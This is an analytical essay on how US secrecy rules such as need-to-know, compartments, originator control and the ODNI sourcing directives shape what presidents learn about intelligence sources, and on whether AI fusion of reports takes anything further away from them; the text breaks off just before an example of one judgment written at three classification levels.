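# Secrecy rules, AI fusion and what leaders can learn about intelligence sources

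## How secret reports reach leaders, and the argument that AI changes little

An intelligence assessment is a finished judgment about something a government cannot easily find out by asking, such as whether a neighbouring state is preparing for war. Analysts draw it from many reports and send it to readers whom the agencies call consumers. A *senior consumer* is a president, minister or top official who receives intelligence to make decisions. In *ai and expertise*, a CIA analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin says that leaders delegate "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot themselves sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missile sites.

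Senior officials who read intelligence reports often do not learn where the information came from. A source whose name gets out may go to prison or die, and a government that learns its line is tapped will stop using it. American agencies therefore apply the *need-to-know* rule, under which a reader must have a security clearance and also need the information for official work. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 briefing paper for members of Congress, describes a paradox central to intelligence work. Intelligence is useful only if it reaches the people who need it, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

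American agencies have begun to use AI for some of the work of getting intelligence from sources to leaders. Whether leaders lose anything as a result depends on how much they could learn about the sources before AI was used, which in turn depends on what happens to a report on its way to them.

### From a source to the president

In an invented case, an official in the transport ministry of a hostile country tells a CIA officer that the army will move missile launchers to the northern border this month. He heard this over dinner from his brother-in-law, who works for the general staff, and has not seen the order himself. He hopes to get an American visa for his daughter. Three of the four things he reported before turned out to be right.

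The officer who meets him is the collector. The CIA calls her an operations officer, and its 2004 recruitment page, *About the Clandestine Community*, describes collecting foreign intelligence as the core of the job. She knows the man's name and knows about the dinner and the visa. She writes down what he told her and may add her own assessment. Collectors have not always felt free to do that. An older CIA article, *Collectors Role in Evaluation*, includes a complaint that some of them took literally a dictum against judging an item's significance, and that valuable judgments were lost as a result. In this case, the collector adds that the man seemed sure of his facts and that he brought up the launchers before she asked.

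Her message goes to a reports officer, which the CIA calls a collection management officer. The CIA's job notice, *Collection Management Officer* (2019), describes the task as evaluating what the clandestine service collects and getting it to decision-makers clearly and concisely, without exposing sources and methods. So the reports officer removes the name, the ministry, the dinner, the brother-in-law and the daughter, since any of these might lead a foreign security service to the man. A *source description* replaces them, giving a short account of the source's access, reliability and possible motives without naming him. Here it might read "an official with indirect access, whose earlier reporting has mostly proved accurate". The reports officer may also add a marking for originator control, which forbids passing the information beyond authorised recipients without the CIA's permission.

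The reports officer sends out a *raw report*, a report from one source or collection system that analysts have not yet weighed against others. The word "raw" is slightly misleading, because two people have already chosen what to keep, and no reader could tell from the phrase "indirect access" that the information came from a brother-in-law talking at dinner.

An analyst then reads the raw report alongside whatever else has come in. Suppose satellite photographs show empty rail wagons near the launchers' base, and a quartermaster orders extra rations for a northern garrison in an intercepted telephone call. No single item settles the matter. In the *assessment*, the analyst concludes that the army is probably preparing to move the launchers, and explains why the government might want to do so now and what would confirm it. The analyst leaves out how much the "probably" depends on the ministry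 official and what else the wagons might be for.

*First Callers* (Treverton 2013), a CIA-sponsored history of the president's daily intelligence briefing under three presidents, quotes Joshua Bolten, George W. Bush's chief of staff. Bolten often felt that analysts were drawing conclusions from little evidence, sometimes from one small piece, and leaving out the steps in between. He supposed they did this to save space. The briefing's format encourages the practice, because many items, by Treverton's account, are single pieces of secretly collected information with a few paragraphs of context, so a president may take what is mostly a raw report for an assessment.

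This briefing, the *President's Daily Brief*, dates to 1961, when an aide to President Kennedy asked the CIA for one publication that held everything worth the president's attention and fit in a breast pocket. It has been kept short ever since. Drawing on fifteen years as a CIA analyst, Root says in *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief* that an item often fills a single page, that the main point belongs in the first sentence, and that the draft goes through many rounds of review. By the end, Root writes, the analysis belongs to the intelligence agencies as a body rather than to the author.

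Treverton describes how the book was produced around 1995. The staff met early in the morning the day before delivery and spent the day finding contributors while drafting went on. By eight in the evening a draft was ready for the CIA's director and its head of analysis, who could receive it at home by secure fax if necessary. Editing continued overnight, and the book was ready by half past five the next morning. After Congress created a director of national intelligence in 2004 to oversee all the agencies, more of them took part in the review, and one item could take most of a week. John Negroponte, the first director, estimated that the CIA still wrote about 95 per cent of the content. A later director, Tulsi Gabbard, said she was moving assembly of the book from the CIA to her own office, according to *The President's Daily Brief*, an article in the online national security publication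 The Cipher Brief.

Editors add text as well as cutting it. They, not the analysts, wrote the headline of the most famous item in the book's history, the warning of 6 August 2001 that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike the United States. In the invented case, an editor might head the page "Missiles Moving to Northern Border", and the analyst's "probably" would appear only in the text below. Sourcing can also be lost at this stage for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The State Department's rival publication, the *Morning Summary*, had no room to list its sources, so they appeared only in a backup copy.

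The last person on the path is the briefer, an experienced analyst who carries the book to the reader. Root recalls that the people who wrote the day's items "brief the briefers" that same morning, so the briefer arrives with notes that go beyond the page. If the president asks how anyone knows about the launchers, the briefer can answer from those notes or bring back an answer from the agency that afternoon or the next day. But the briefer usually did not write the item, and the president does not hear the background in the notes unless a question brings it up.

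Presidents have differed in how much they get from this last step. George H. W. Bush, who had once run the CIA, read the book in front of a CIA officer, with his national security adviser or deputy adviser in the room. Bill Clinton sometimes read it later in the day, and for part of his first year the briefers had no direct access to him. From early 2007, George W. Bush invited the analysts themselves into the Oval Office for what his staff called deep dives, sessions of half an hour or more on one subject. Treverton's history ends with George W. Bush's presidency.

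### AI fusion and its standing in 2026

*AI fusion* is the use of AI to combine reports from several kinds of source into one finding or text. The analyst in the invented case did this by hand with the official's tip, the photographs and the telephone call. An AI system could do it in stages. One program transcribes and translates the call, and another identifies rail wagons in the photographs, so that software can compare both with the written report. A further program links items that concern the same place, unit or week. A language model then uses the linked items to write the paragraph reporting that the army is probably preparing to move launchers north. The ministry official's report is now one of perhaps several hundred inputs, and the paragraph need not show how much it contributed to the finding.

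The early stages are routine in American intelligence. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief lists a National Security Agency programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, the military's Project Maven, which automates the reading of imagery, and OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarises public material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. These tools mostly handle one kind of material each. Combining different kinds is harder, and the piece's clearest example is the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026, when AI combined data from across the battlefield to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets. Choosing targets is different from advising a president on what a foreign government intends. For analysis more broadly, *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, still made its proposals depend on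 "substantial advances" in AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets.

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing the news organisation Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". The event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation concerned with AI and national security, uses the weaker phrase "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate the report. Neither Defense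 One nor Semafor gives the report's subject, sources or readers, so it may have been a work of AI fusion for the White House or a routine digest of foreign newspapers.

Ellis said the CIA will put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use, and into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis, and flag trends for human review. In the example of the invented report, the analyst and the editors do this work. Ellis insisted that the AI will not do the analysts' thinking for them. Within a decade, though, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

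The briefer's step may change too. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece presents a scenario in which an ambassador or a military commander questions an AI system and gets a validated assessment in the half hour before a meeting, and it argues that elements of this already exist. It also says, in a passage about imagery, that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, though it does not name them. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the April event that analysts should experiment broadly but keep unrefined AI output away from policymakers. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not afford to wait for a risk-free approach. About ten weeks later, news broke that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because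 of a flawed report prepared with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

### The sceptical argument

It is natural to worry that a president who reads a machine's paragraph about the launchers will have no idea what lies behind it. The sceptic's reply is that the president had no idea before. The brother-in-law vanished at the reports officer's desk, long before any language model could have lost track of him. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

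1. Secrecy rules withhold most of the sourcing behind assessments from senior consumers.
2. In practice, leaders seldom get past those rules.
3. AI fusion hides no more of the sourcing than the rules already do.
4. A leader's power to question an assessment depends on seeing its sources.

Therefore AI fusion takes little away from leaders.

This argument is reconstructed from the statements of several people, most of whom were making a different point. The first premise draws on the need-to-know rule as the Congressional Research Service describes it, though that description covers officials in general and does not list what a president may not see. George H. W. Bush added a reason as a reader of the daily brief. He kept the circle of recipients small because he thought the people who prepared it, bound by oath to protect sources and methods, would otherwise "pull back" and be less than frank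 with him.

A remark by Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, is relevant to the second premise. He said that decision-makers trust the experts and so take the facts in an intelligence report "pretty much wholesale". They are more doubtful of the experts' interpretations, and much more doubtful of their predictions. This bears on how often leaders try to examine the basis for a factual claim, but the premise also depends on whether they would succeed if they tried.

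The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who build intelligence programmes, gives the third premise some support. It argues that finished assessments have always lost the most important part of the analyst's work. The alternatives an analyst considered and the biases of the sources, the practitioners write, "do not travel with the document". If that is right, human-written pages were already opaque, as Bolten's complaint about missing steps also suggests. But the practitioners do not side with the sceptic. They want analysts to record their judgments as they make them, and they refuse to let AI make those judgments because, they argue, a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion.

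The argument needs its fourth premise, which none of these people asserts. If the first three are true, they show only that a president sees about as much of the sourcing after AI fusion as before. To conclude that the president has lost little, the sceptic must also assume that seeing the sources was what made questioning possible. If a president could test the judgment about the launchers in some other way, AI might remove that option without hiding anything new.

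Critics of this argument say that leaders also learned about sources by questioning the people who briefed them. Robert Gates, deputy national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, recalled asking briefers, "Do you have any evidence for that?" If AI takes over the work of analysts and briefers, it may remove the people who could say, when asked, what a judgment rests on, how good that basis is and what is missing.

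## Need-to-know, compartments and originator control

The sceptic's first premise is that secrecy rules keep senior consumers from seeing most of the sourcing behind assessments. In the United States those rules are mainly need-to-know, compartments and originator control (ORCON). All of them can apply to the same document, but they restrict different people, and they bind a president far less than anyone else.

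### One report under three restrictions

In the invented case, a quartermaster telephoned an order for extra rations for a northern garrison, and the call was intercepted. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sends the call out as a raw report. The top line reads "Top Secret", followed by the name of a compartment for intercepted communications and the word ORCON. Top Secret is the highest of three classification levels in President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009), and it covers information whose leak could be expected to do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Need-to-know has no marking because it applies to everything classified.

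Need-to-know is a decision about one reader and one piece of information. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, defined it in a 1995 directive, *Security Policy for Sensitive Compartmented Information and Security Policy Manual*. Someone who lawfully holds the information must determine that the other person requires it "to perform a lawful and authorized function". A CIA economist who studies the hostile country's banks may have a Top Secret clearance and belong to the right compartment, and still have no need to know about garrison rations. A colleague who holds the report is supposed to refuse to show it to the economist. Another executive order, the White House's *Access to Classified Information*, applies the same rule to every government employee.

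A *compartment* is a category of secret information open only to people specifically approved for it. The 1995 directive describes the contents as information "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods, or analytical processes", which agencies must handle inside a formal system of access control. Before admitting someone, an agency establishes that the person needs the information and checks the results of a background investigation. It then gives a briefing that reveals none of the secrets, after which the person can still back out. Those who continue sign a nondisclosure agreement, which the government keeps for 70 years and which requires them to submit related writings for review before publication. They learn what the compartment protects only after signing. A State Department officer who follows the hostile army every day clearly needs the quartermaster's call, but cannot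 read it without completing these steps.

ORCON limits how people who already have the report can share it. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analytic service, may want to forward the report of the call to a Treasury colleague who has the clearance, belongs to the compartment and is working on sanctions against the hostile army's suppliers. If the NSA did not list the Treasury as a recipient, she must ask the NSA first. Her judgment that the colleague needs the report satisfies need-to-know, but ORCON leaves the decision to the agency that produced the information.

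### The duty to protect sources

These restrictions rest on a statute in the U.S. Code that requires the director of national intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods "from unauthorized disclosure". Congress tightened the wording in December 2022. It added a duty to establish and enforce policies for this purpose and changed "guidelines" for the agencies to "requirements", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

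One of those requirements is to prepare intelligence products with the source information removed. Congress wanted intelligence to spread more widely, and a page that reveals no source can carry a lower classification and go to more people. The same section requires the director to ensure that intelligence reaches the president, and to have policies for resolving conflicts between sharing information and protecting its sources. Presidents tend to get pages without sources because agencies write most pages for many readers, not because the law singles presidents out.

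The 1995 directive was more specific about how much readers should be told about sourcing. Agencies were to supply only the details of sources and methods that the recipient's official requirements made necessary. Those who wrote finished assessments had three options, in order of preference: leave the details out, disguise them, or describe them in general terms. If a subject made no sense without the details, the writers were to put them in a separate supplement and send it only to members of the compartment. The Director of Central Intelligence also told writers to take special care when advising readers on how reliable the sources were, since that too might reveal a secret. The directive covered every publication of the intelligence agencies, including National Intelligence Estimates, their formal joint assessments.

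Under such a rule, the assessment about the launchers might mention "sensitive reporting" and leave out that anyone had intercepted a call. But the test was what the recipient required, and that varies. An official reading for background may need only the conclusion, while a president deciding whether to bomb the railway line arguably needs to know that the case rests on a ration order and a dinner conversation. The directive left this judgment to the people who produced and distributed the intelligence, who usually made it before the reader had asked anything.

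Agencies do keep a record of the reports used in an assessment. Under the 2009 order, anyone who writes a new document from classified ones must carry their markings forward and, if there are several source documents, list them. The list names each report, for example "NSA report of 4 March", so that others can work out how long the new document must stay secret. It does not identify the people or telephones behind the reports, or show how much each report mattered to the conclusion.

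### How originator control works

ORCON came into force under that name on 5 October 1975. Under the original rule, nobody could send a marked document beyond the headquarters of the organisations that received it, or copy information from it into another report, without the originator's permission. The rule appears in the CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* (1975), a file of internal messages.

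The marking caused trouble within about a month. On 7 November the DIA complained that one of its warnings, concerning Syria, had reached the American commander in Europe 12 hours late because officials disagreed about what the marking meant and then had to disguise the sensitive parts. The DIA wanted a standard way for duty officers to pass marked material to commanders quickly. The CIA's clandestine service refused to give blanket permission, noting that officers could call its clearance office by day and another office at night. It did agree that a commander who had already received a CIA report could also have the DIA's analysis of that report, under the same markings. The CIA thought the complaint somewhat overdone. Its clearance office saw no sign that the rule had materially impeded the more important intelligence publications, whose editors were used to asking for permission.

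The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later replaced the rules of that period with milder and much more detailed guidance, ICPG 710.1. *Application of Dissemination Controls* lets an agency use the marking only case by case, and only where no other marking would give reasonable protection. The main ground for using it is that the information would help an adversary identify and counter a source or method, and that the classification level and other controls are not enough to prevent this. An agency may also mark assessments of its own vulnerabilities, information used in investigations or operations, and foreign material received on condition that it carry the marking. A further ground covers information whose leak could prompt a foreign government to begin counterintelligence work, which seems to include nearly any report from a human source.

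Recipients may share the report fairly freely inside their own organisation. They may also pass it up to their controlling headquarters and to officials who directly support their department's Secretary, and down to subordinate offices in the department and those offices' immediate customers. The DIA analyst can therefore pass the quartermaster's call to the Secretary of Defense's aides without asking the NSA, but not to the Treasury. In this respect, ORCON restricts sharing between departments more than it restricts sharing with the leaders of a recipient's own department. Recipients also need permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on the information.

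An assessment that uses ORCON material, even in part, may go only to the authorised recipients of that material unless the originator agrees to wider distribution. Suppose the CIA sent the ministry official's report to eight offices, the NSA sent the quartermaster's call to ten, and five offices received both. An assessment that draws on both reports may go to those five offices and to the people they may share with. Using a third ORCON report could shorten the list further. ODNI wrote this rule for offices and their staff, not for AI systems that read hundreds of reports at once.

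Control extends to assessments because a paraphrase can still reveal a secret. If the rule covered only the original report, an analyst could restate its contents and send the new text anywhere. When others asked in 1975 why whole publications should carry the marking, the CIA argued that readers could otherwise extract the information and pass it on without the originator ever knowing. The drawback is that an analyst who wants a wide readership has a motive to leave out the best evidence or use a weaker version of it.

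ODNI tries to reduce that problem by making originators separate details of the source from what it reported. One method is the *tearline*, a line across the page with a disguised version below it that recipients may pass on more widely. Above the line, the NSA might give the unit, the time of the call and the quartermaster's words. Below it, the NSA would write only "The northern garrison has ordered extra rations." Originators should also agree in advance, as far as they can, which other readers may have the full text, and state this at the start of the document.

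Anyone who wants to share the rest must submit a request that explains why the new reader needs the information and lists every proposed use and recipient by agency. The originating agency must review the request within three days, then either decide or justify taking longer, generally no more than seven days. If the information calls for immediate action, such as a military operation or an arrest, the requester can ask for an urgent answer. The originator must then reply as soon as possible and within 24 hours, a limit twice as long as the delay the DIA complained of in 1975. A separate emergency procedure covers imminent threats to life or to the homeland when an answer is needed in under eight hours. An originator that refuses a request must give its reasons in writing. The requesting agency can dispute the refusal and eventually appeal to the director of national intelligence or the director's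 delegate. It can also challenge the use of the marking itself.

On paper, then, an originator cannot leave a request unanswered. But the applicant must know that the report exists and be able to say who needs it, and the rules are written for an agency with days to spare. The president's daily book goes from first draft to delivery in about a day, so an editor who learns in the evening that a sentence needs clearance for an additional reader may well cut it.

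Some reports go through even more restricted channels. ODNI lists several, including a Sensitive Source Reporting Program, an NSA Executive Series, and reports that go only to named readers under arrangements with the White House's national security staff. These channels have their own handling rules in addition to ORCON, and a senior consumer can receive a report through them that few analysts have seen. The public list of markings is also incomplete, since ODNI notes in its 2016 manual of security markings that some appear only in an unpublished register.

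### What the CIA found when it asked its own staff

The CIA once tried to find out whether compartments keep useful information from people inside the intelligence agencies. In March 1977 its Center for the Study of Intelligence finished *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA 1977), a secret study that the government later released with many deletions. Members of a codeword compartment mark its documents with a secret word, and most of these compartments protected interceptions and overhead photography.

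Compartmented intelligence was a large part of the CIA's work. In 1975 one CIA office distributed 444,870 compartmented intelligence reports and 98,551 others. Some 86 per cent of CIA employees could see compartmented communications intelligence, and 60 per cent could see the photographs from satellites and spy planes.

The researchers collected 163 questionnaires from staff of different directorates, jobs and grades. They considered the sample representative, although it was not strictly random. Seventy-three per cent said that nobody had denied them codeword information and that they received it regularly when they needed it. On this evidence, compartments were not a serious problem.

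People who worked closely with the compartments gave less favourable accounts in interviews. Some analysts complained that the NSA gave them summaries of intercepted messages when they wanted the full text, and withheld technical details about the interception that they needed to judge it. Two Navy compartments admitted so few CIA people that managers briefed staff in and out to free up places, so more people learned the secrets than a larger quota would have required. Analysts who disguised sources for wider publication had little guidance and tight deadlines. Two experienced ones told the researchers that they "play it safe" and quickly cut whatever looked sensitive. By one estimate, disguising a report removed between a quarter and a third of its information.

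One reason to trust the interviews more than the 73 per cent figure is that people can report a refusal only if they know there was something to refuse. The CIA researchers had trouble finding anyone cleared for every compartment, or even anyone who knew that all of them existed. They also described analysts who never asked for helpful satellite photographs because they did not know the photographs were available, and who would therefore have had no complaint to report in a questionnaire.

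The second half of the study turns from who gets access to what each kind of reader needs to know. Agencies had designed the compartments around collectors and divided people into collectors and consumers of information. The researchers objected that analysts fit neither group, and that they need to know less than collectors but more than final consumers. An analyst with an unconfirmed report of a new missile, for example, has to know that a satellite could photograph the site again at another hour, when the sun is at a better angle, but not how the operators would arrange it. The final consumer needs to know that a collection system exists, what it can reveal and how reliable it is, but not the technical processes.

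This gives the sceptic's first premise some support but also limits it. The researchers thought the final consumer should see less of the sourcing than the analyst. But they also thought the consumer should be told about reliability, so a reader who received a judgment with no idea of how good its basis was would have been told too little even by the standard of the secrecy system's own reviewers. The researchers also wanted formal criteria for what each type of reader needs to know, and they listed "top policy maker" separately from "consumer". They evidently did not expect a president to have the same needs as an ordinary reader of finished intelligence.

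They quoted a warning analyst who went further, arguing that in a crisis, when an enemy prepares a surprise, the analyst's need to know "may be as great, if not greater" than the policymaker's, since somebody has to connect the pieces. The clearest example was Pearl Harbor. Before the Japanese attack in 1941, a written agreement on intercepted communications named only nine recipients, essentially the top civilian and military officials concerned with national security. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive the decoded Japanese messages. No one combined the messages with the other evidence, so the top officials had the raw material but no assessment.

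Combining material from different collection systems was already called "fusion" in 1977, and the researchers doubted that compartments hindered any other kind of work as much. Forty years later the agencies were still looking for ways round this barrier. In December 2017 Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, issued guidance that let agencies group overlapping secret programmes into a "portfolio" and give everyone working on it access to all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *IC “Portfolios” Overcome Compartmentalization of Intelligence* describes this as, in effect, a reversal of compartmentalisation. The change helps the staff inside a portfolio, but senior consumers get more information only if those staff pass more on.

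### Whether the rules bind a president

A president has wider access than the economist or the DIA analyst. The office itself entitles a president to see everything that the intelligence agencies gather or write, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information* (December 2011). The report is slightly more cautious about sources, stating that the president, the vice-president and a few cabinet officials "arguably" see more sensitive material than Congress does, including information about sources and methods. The President's Daily Brief can contain details of sources and operations, which is one reason so few people receive it. Analysts often see such details only if they have a need to know.

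The texts of the rules support the same conclusion. The classification system rests on an executive order, which one president signs and the next can replace, and the order lists the president first among those who may classify information. ORCON is guidance from the director of national intelligence to the agencies, and the director answers to the president. The statute forbids *unauthorised* disclosure, and it is hard to see how answering a request from the head of the executive branch could be unauthorised. A CIA officer who refused to give a president the ministry official's name could argue that refusing was prudent, and many would, but these texts would give the officer little legal support.

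Presidents can also delegate this power. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official told DiMolfetta that someone who did not care about exposing hacking tools, harming relations with allies or getting people killed "could declassify a lot". The official did not suggest that any rule would stop such a person.

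A president loses the privilege on leaving office. According to The IT Law Wiki, the 2009 order lets officials waive the need-to-know requirement for former presidents, which implies that it otherwise applies to them. Other senior officials' access depends on the president, who chooses which of them receive the daily brief. Members of Congress have less access. The agencies do not routinely give them sources' identities, collection methods, raw reports or the daily brief.

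Members of Congress have sometimes overcome even these limits by pressing for access. While investigating CIA operations in Nicaragua in the 1980s, the intelligence committees asked for the identities of certain sources and got them. The Congressional Research Service records other occasions when members obtained raw reports to check judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. But George W. Bush refused to let the congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 see the warning he had received about bin Laden that August. Requests were most likely to succeed when they named a particular document or judgment and the White House had no strong reason to resist.

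A president doesn't have to persuade the White House, but still has to ask for something in particular. According to the page about the launchers, the army is "probably" preparing to move them. The page doesn't reveal that a brother-in-law exists, or that the NSA holds a transcript whose exact words might sound less warlike than the summary. A president who simply asks for the sources might get raw reports with the revealing details already removed. To learn more, the president would have to guess that "indirect access" hides something worth knowing and tell the CIA to produce it. The CIA's researchers found the same difficulty among trained analysts, who did not ask for photographs they had never heard of. A president has far less time than an analyst to find out what exists.

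The first premise is therefore a fairly good description of what reaches a president's desk, but a poor one of what a president may demand. Secrecy rules can be a real barrier for a cabinet officer or a legislator. For a president, they mostly set a default that holds unless the president, or someone close to the president, knows enough to override it. The premise therefore supports the sceptic's case less than it seems to. If the law itself hid the sources from presidents, AI could hardly reduce their access. But when the obstacle is not knowing what to ask, a president's access depends heavily on having someone present who can suggest the question.

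### Access in 2025 and 2026

Intelligence sharing also depends on whether officials are willing to work together, whatever the markings permit. In a Reuters report of 3 November, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said sharing had slowed, and at times stopped, during President Trump's second term.

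Much of the trouble came from a feud between the CIA and Tulsi Gabbard's office, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group in that office that combines the views of all 18 agencies. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects like Iran and Russia. It also lost staff to budget cuts, and two people familiar with the matter said its output slowed. According to five current and former officials, it produced no assessment focused on the war in Iran, at a time when the White House was weighing whether to resume strikes there.

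Other interruptions were shorter. Gabbard's office accused lawmakers of leaking and briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Late in 2025 the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks. FBI leaders thought the centre's head was exceeding his authority by trying to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk.

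The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully" in the daily brief and in the council's work, and an ODNI official said that the number of assessments had stayed close to its historical level. Even the critics agree that the CIA kept sharing intelligence with the council while CIA analysts concentrated on their own assessments. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed the election-threat briefings to Congress that her office had stopped. A later version of Banco and Landay's story added that the CIA had begun co-writing some of the council's assessments again in recent months.

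The officials did not blame a compartment or an ORCON marking in any of these episodes. The president's formal right to see everything did not change either, but it was of little use where no one had done the work. A president can order the CIA to hand over a report, and can also order a joint assessment of Iran, but only after noticing that there isn't one. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The three officials did not say which subjects the analysts were avoiding.

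## What readers are told in place of the source

A president who asks how anyone knows about the launchers might want any of four things. The first is the source's identity, such as the transport ministry official's name or the telephone line the quartermaster used. The second is the source description, the short account of access and reliability that the reports officer wrote in place of the name. The third is a citation, which identifies the raw report so that someone can find it. The fourth is a summary of how strong the evidence is overall, for example that the judgment rests mainly on one person with indirect access.

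Secrecy rules protect a source's identity most strictly, and even the analyst who writes the assessment usually doesn't know it. The rules allow a source description but limit its detail, because its purpose is to let a report be shared without the name. A citation reveals little, since it can be just a number, but a reader still needs the right clearance and compartment, and perhaps the originator's permission, to open the cited report. A summary of the sourcing is the easiest to write safely. "One indirect source, with some support from photographs" would give a foreign security service little help in finding the official behind the information.

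So it is nearly true that leaders cannot learn who the sources are, but they may be able to learn the other three things. Identity is also arguably the least useful of the four to a president, who would not recognize the name of an official in a foreign transport ministry. It would be more useful to know that the official was repeating what someone else had told him.

### What the sourcing directive requires

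American agencies have written rules on what to tell readers about sources. ODNI issued the first version in October 2007, after the failure over Iraq's weapons, when analysts had relied on reports that looked independent but were not. The aim was to help consumers "better understand the quantity and quality of information underlying the analysis", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. Its replacement, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), is dated 22 January 2015 and is still the version listed in the Federation's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an index of the public rules.

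ICD 206 requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, or when a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence depends on a source. The note gives the agency that published the source report or, for a report from a foreign partner service, the country. It includes the report's title, date, any page number and an identifier precise enough to retrieve it. It also gives the classification of the note, the information used and the report as a whole.

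The note should point to the most original report that presents the information in usable form. If the Defense Intelligence Agency repeats the CIA's account of what the ministry official said, the analyst should cite the CIA. This makes it harder for one report to look like two, although it doesn't reveal when two separate reports come from the same person. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not just to show how widely they searched, so the notes don't reliably show where an analyst looked and found nothing.

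The source description should appear in the main text or, failing that, in the endnote. It can cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, whether anyone has validated the source, how old the information is, and whether the other side may be planting it. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, the analyst must take the description from the report itself, and must flag and explain any substantial change. This rule discourages analysts from making a weak source sound better, but it also prevents them from restoring details that the reports officer removed. The ministry official hopes to get his daughter an American visa, which might tempt him to tell the CIA what he thinks it wants to hear, but that motive won't appear in the assessment unless it is in the raw report.

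ODNI calls the summary of the evidence a source summary statement. It should explain the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. Unlike the endnotes, it is only "strongly encouraged", though ODNI adds that it becomes more important as the sources grow in number and complexity. These priorities seem backwards for senior readers, because a busy reader could use the summary, while endnotes mainly help people who can look up the reports, which a president will seldom do.

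A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, covers every analytic product. Its first standard of analytic craft requires a product to properly describe the quality and credibility of its sources. The directive relies on the source descriptions in ICD 206 for this, and again encourages analysts to write a summary. Other standards require analysts to separate information from their assumptions and judgments, and to explain the causes of their uncertainty, including gaps in the evidence.

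ICD 203 also defines words like "probably", which means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts may state their confidence as well, but not in the same sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgment and likelihood concerns the event. The analyst writing the page about the launchers could say that the army is probably preparing to move them, and then that confidence in this is low because so much depends on one indirect source. A president who knows the system would learn something about the sources from the word "low" alone. But ODNI wants analysts to apply the standards to suit the product's purpose, deadline and customers, so a one-page item may do less to meet them than a long study.

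### What agencies may leave out

ICD 206 applies only to types of product on a central list. Agencies nominate these types in consultation with ODNI, so they influence which of their own publications the rule covers. An agency can also ask ODNI to exempt a type of product from particular provisions if it expects mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. The request must be in writing and explain why the requirements are not feasible.

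Sourcing detail must also fit the product's classification. If a complete endnote would be classified higher than the text it supports, the analyst may omit parts of the note, as long as someone with the right access could still find the report. A title such as "Conversation with a Transport Ministry Official" would be an obvious part to omit. When an agency prepares a less classified version, it modifies the sourcing or, if necessary, removes it. Before releasing a product to the public, it removes all sourcing. One kind of report number is unclassified, so it can remain when the rest of a note is removed.

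In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing, but it must reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The delay matters little to a historian or an inspector, but sourcing that arrives next month can't help a president who has to decide tonight whether to bomb the railway line.

Agencies must keep the complete version as a document of record. For at least a year, they must also keep a record of sources that would otherwise be lost, such as an analyst's telephone conversation. So for a product on the list, someone should be able to reconstruct most of what it was based on, whichever version the reader received.

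Another directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, covers versions for wider audiences. A less classified version must agree with the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and words of probability. When reports of similar credibility contain similar information at different classifications, analysts should use the least classified one. Readers of a less classified version should therefore get the same conclusion but less information to test it with.

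### One judgment at three levels

Suppose the analyst writes up the launchers in full, with a summary of the sources. The Top Secret version might read:

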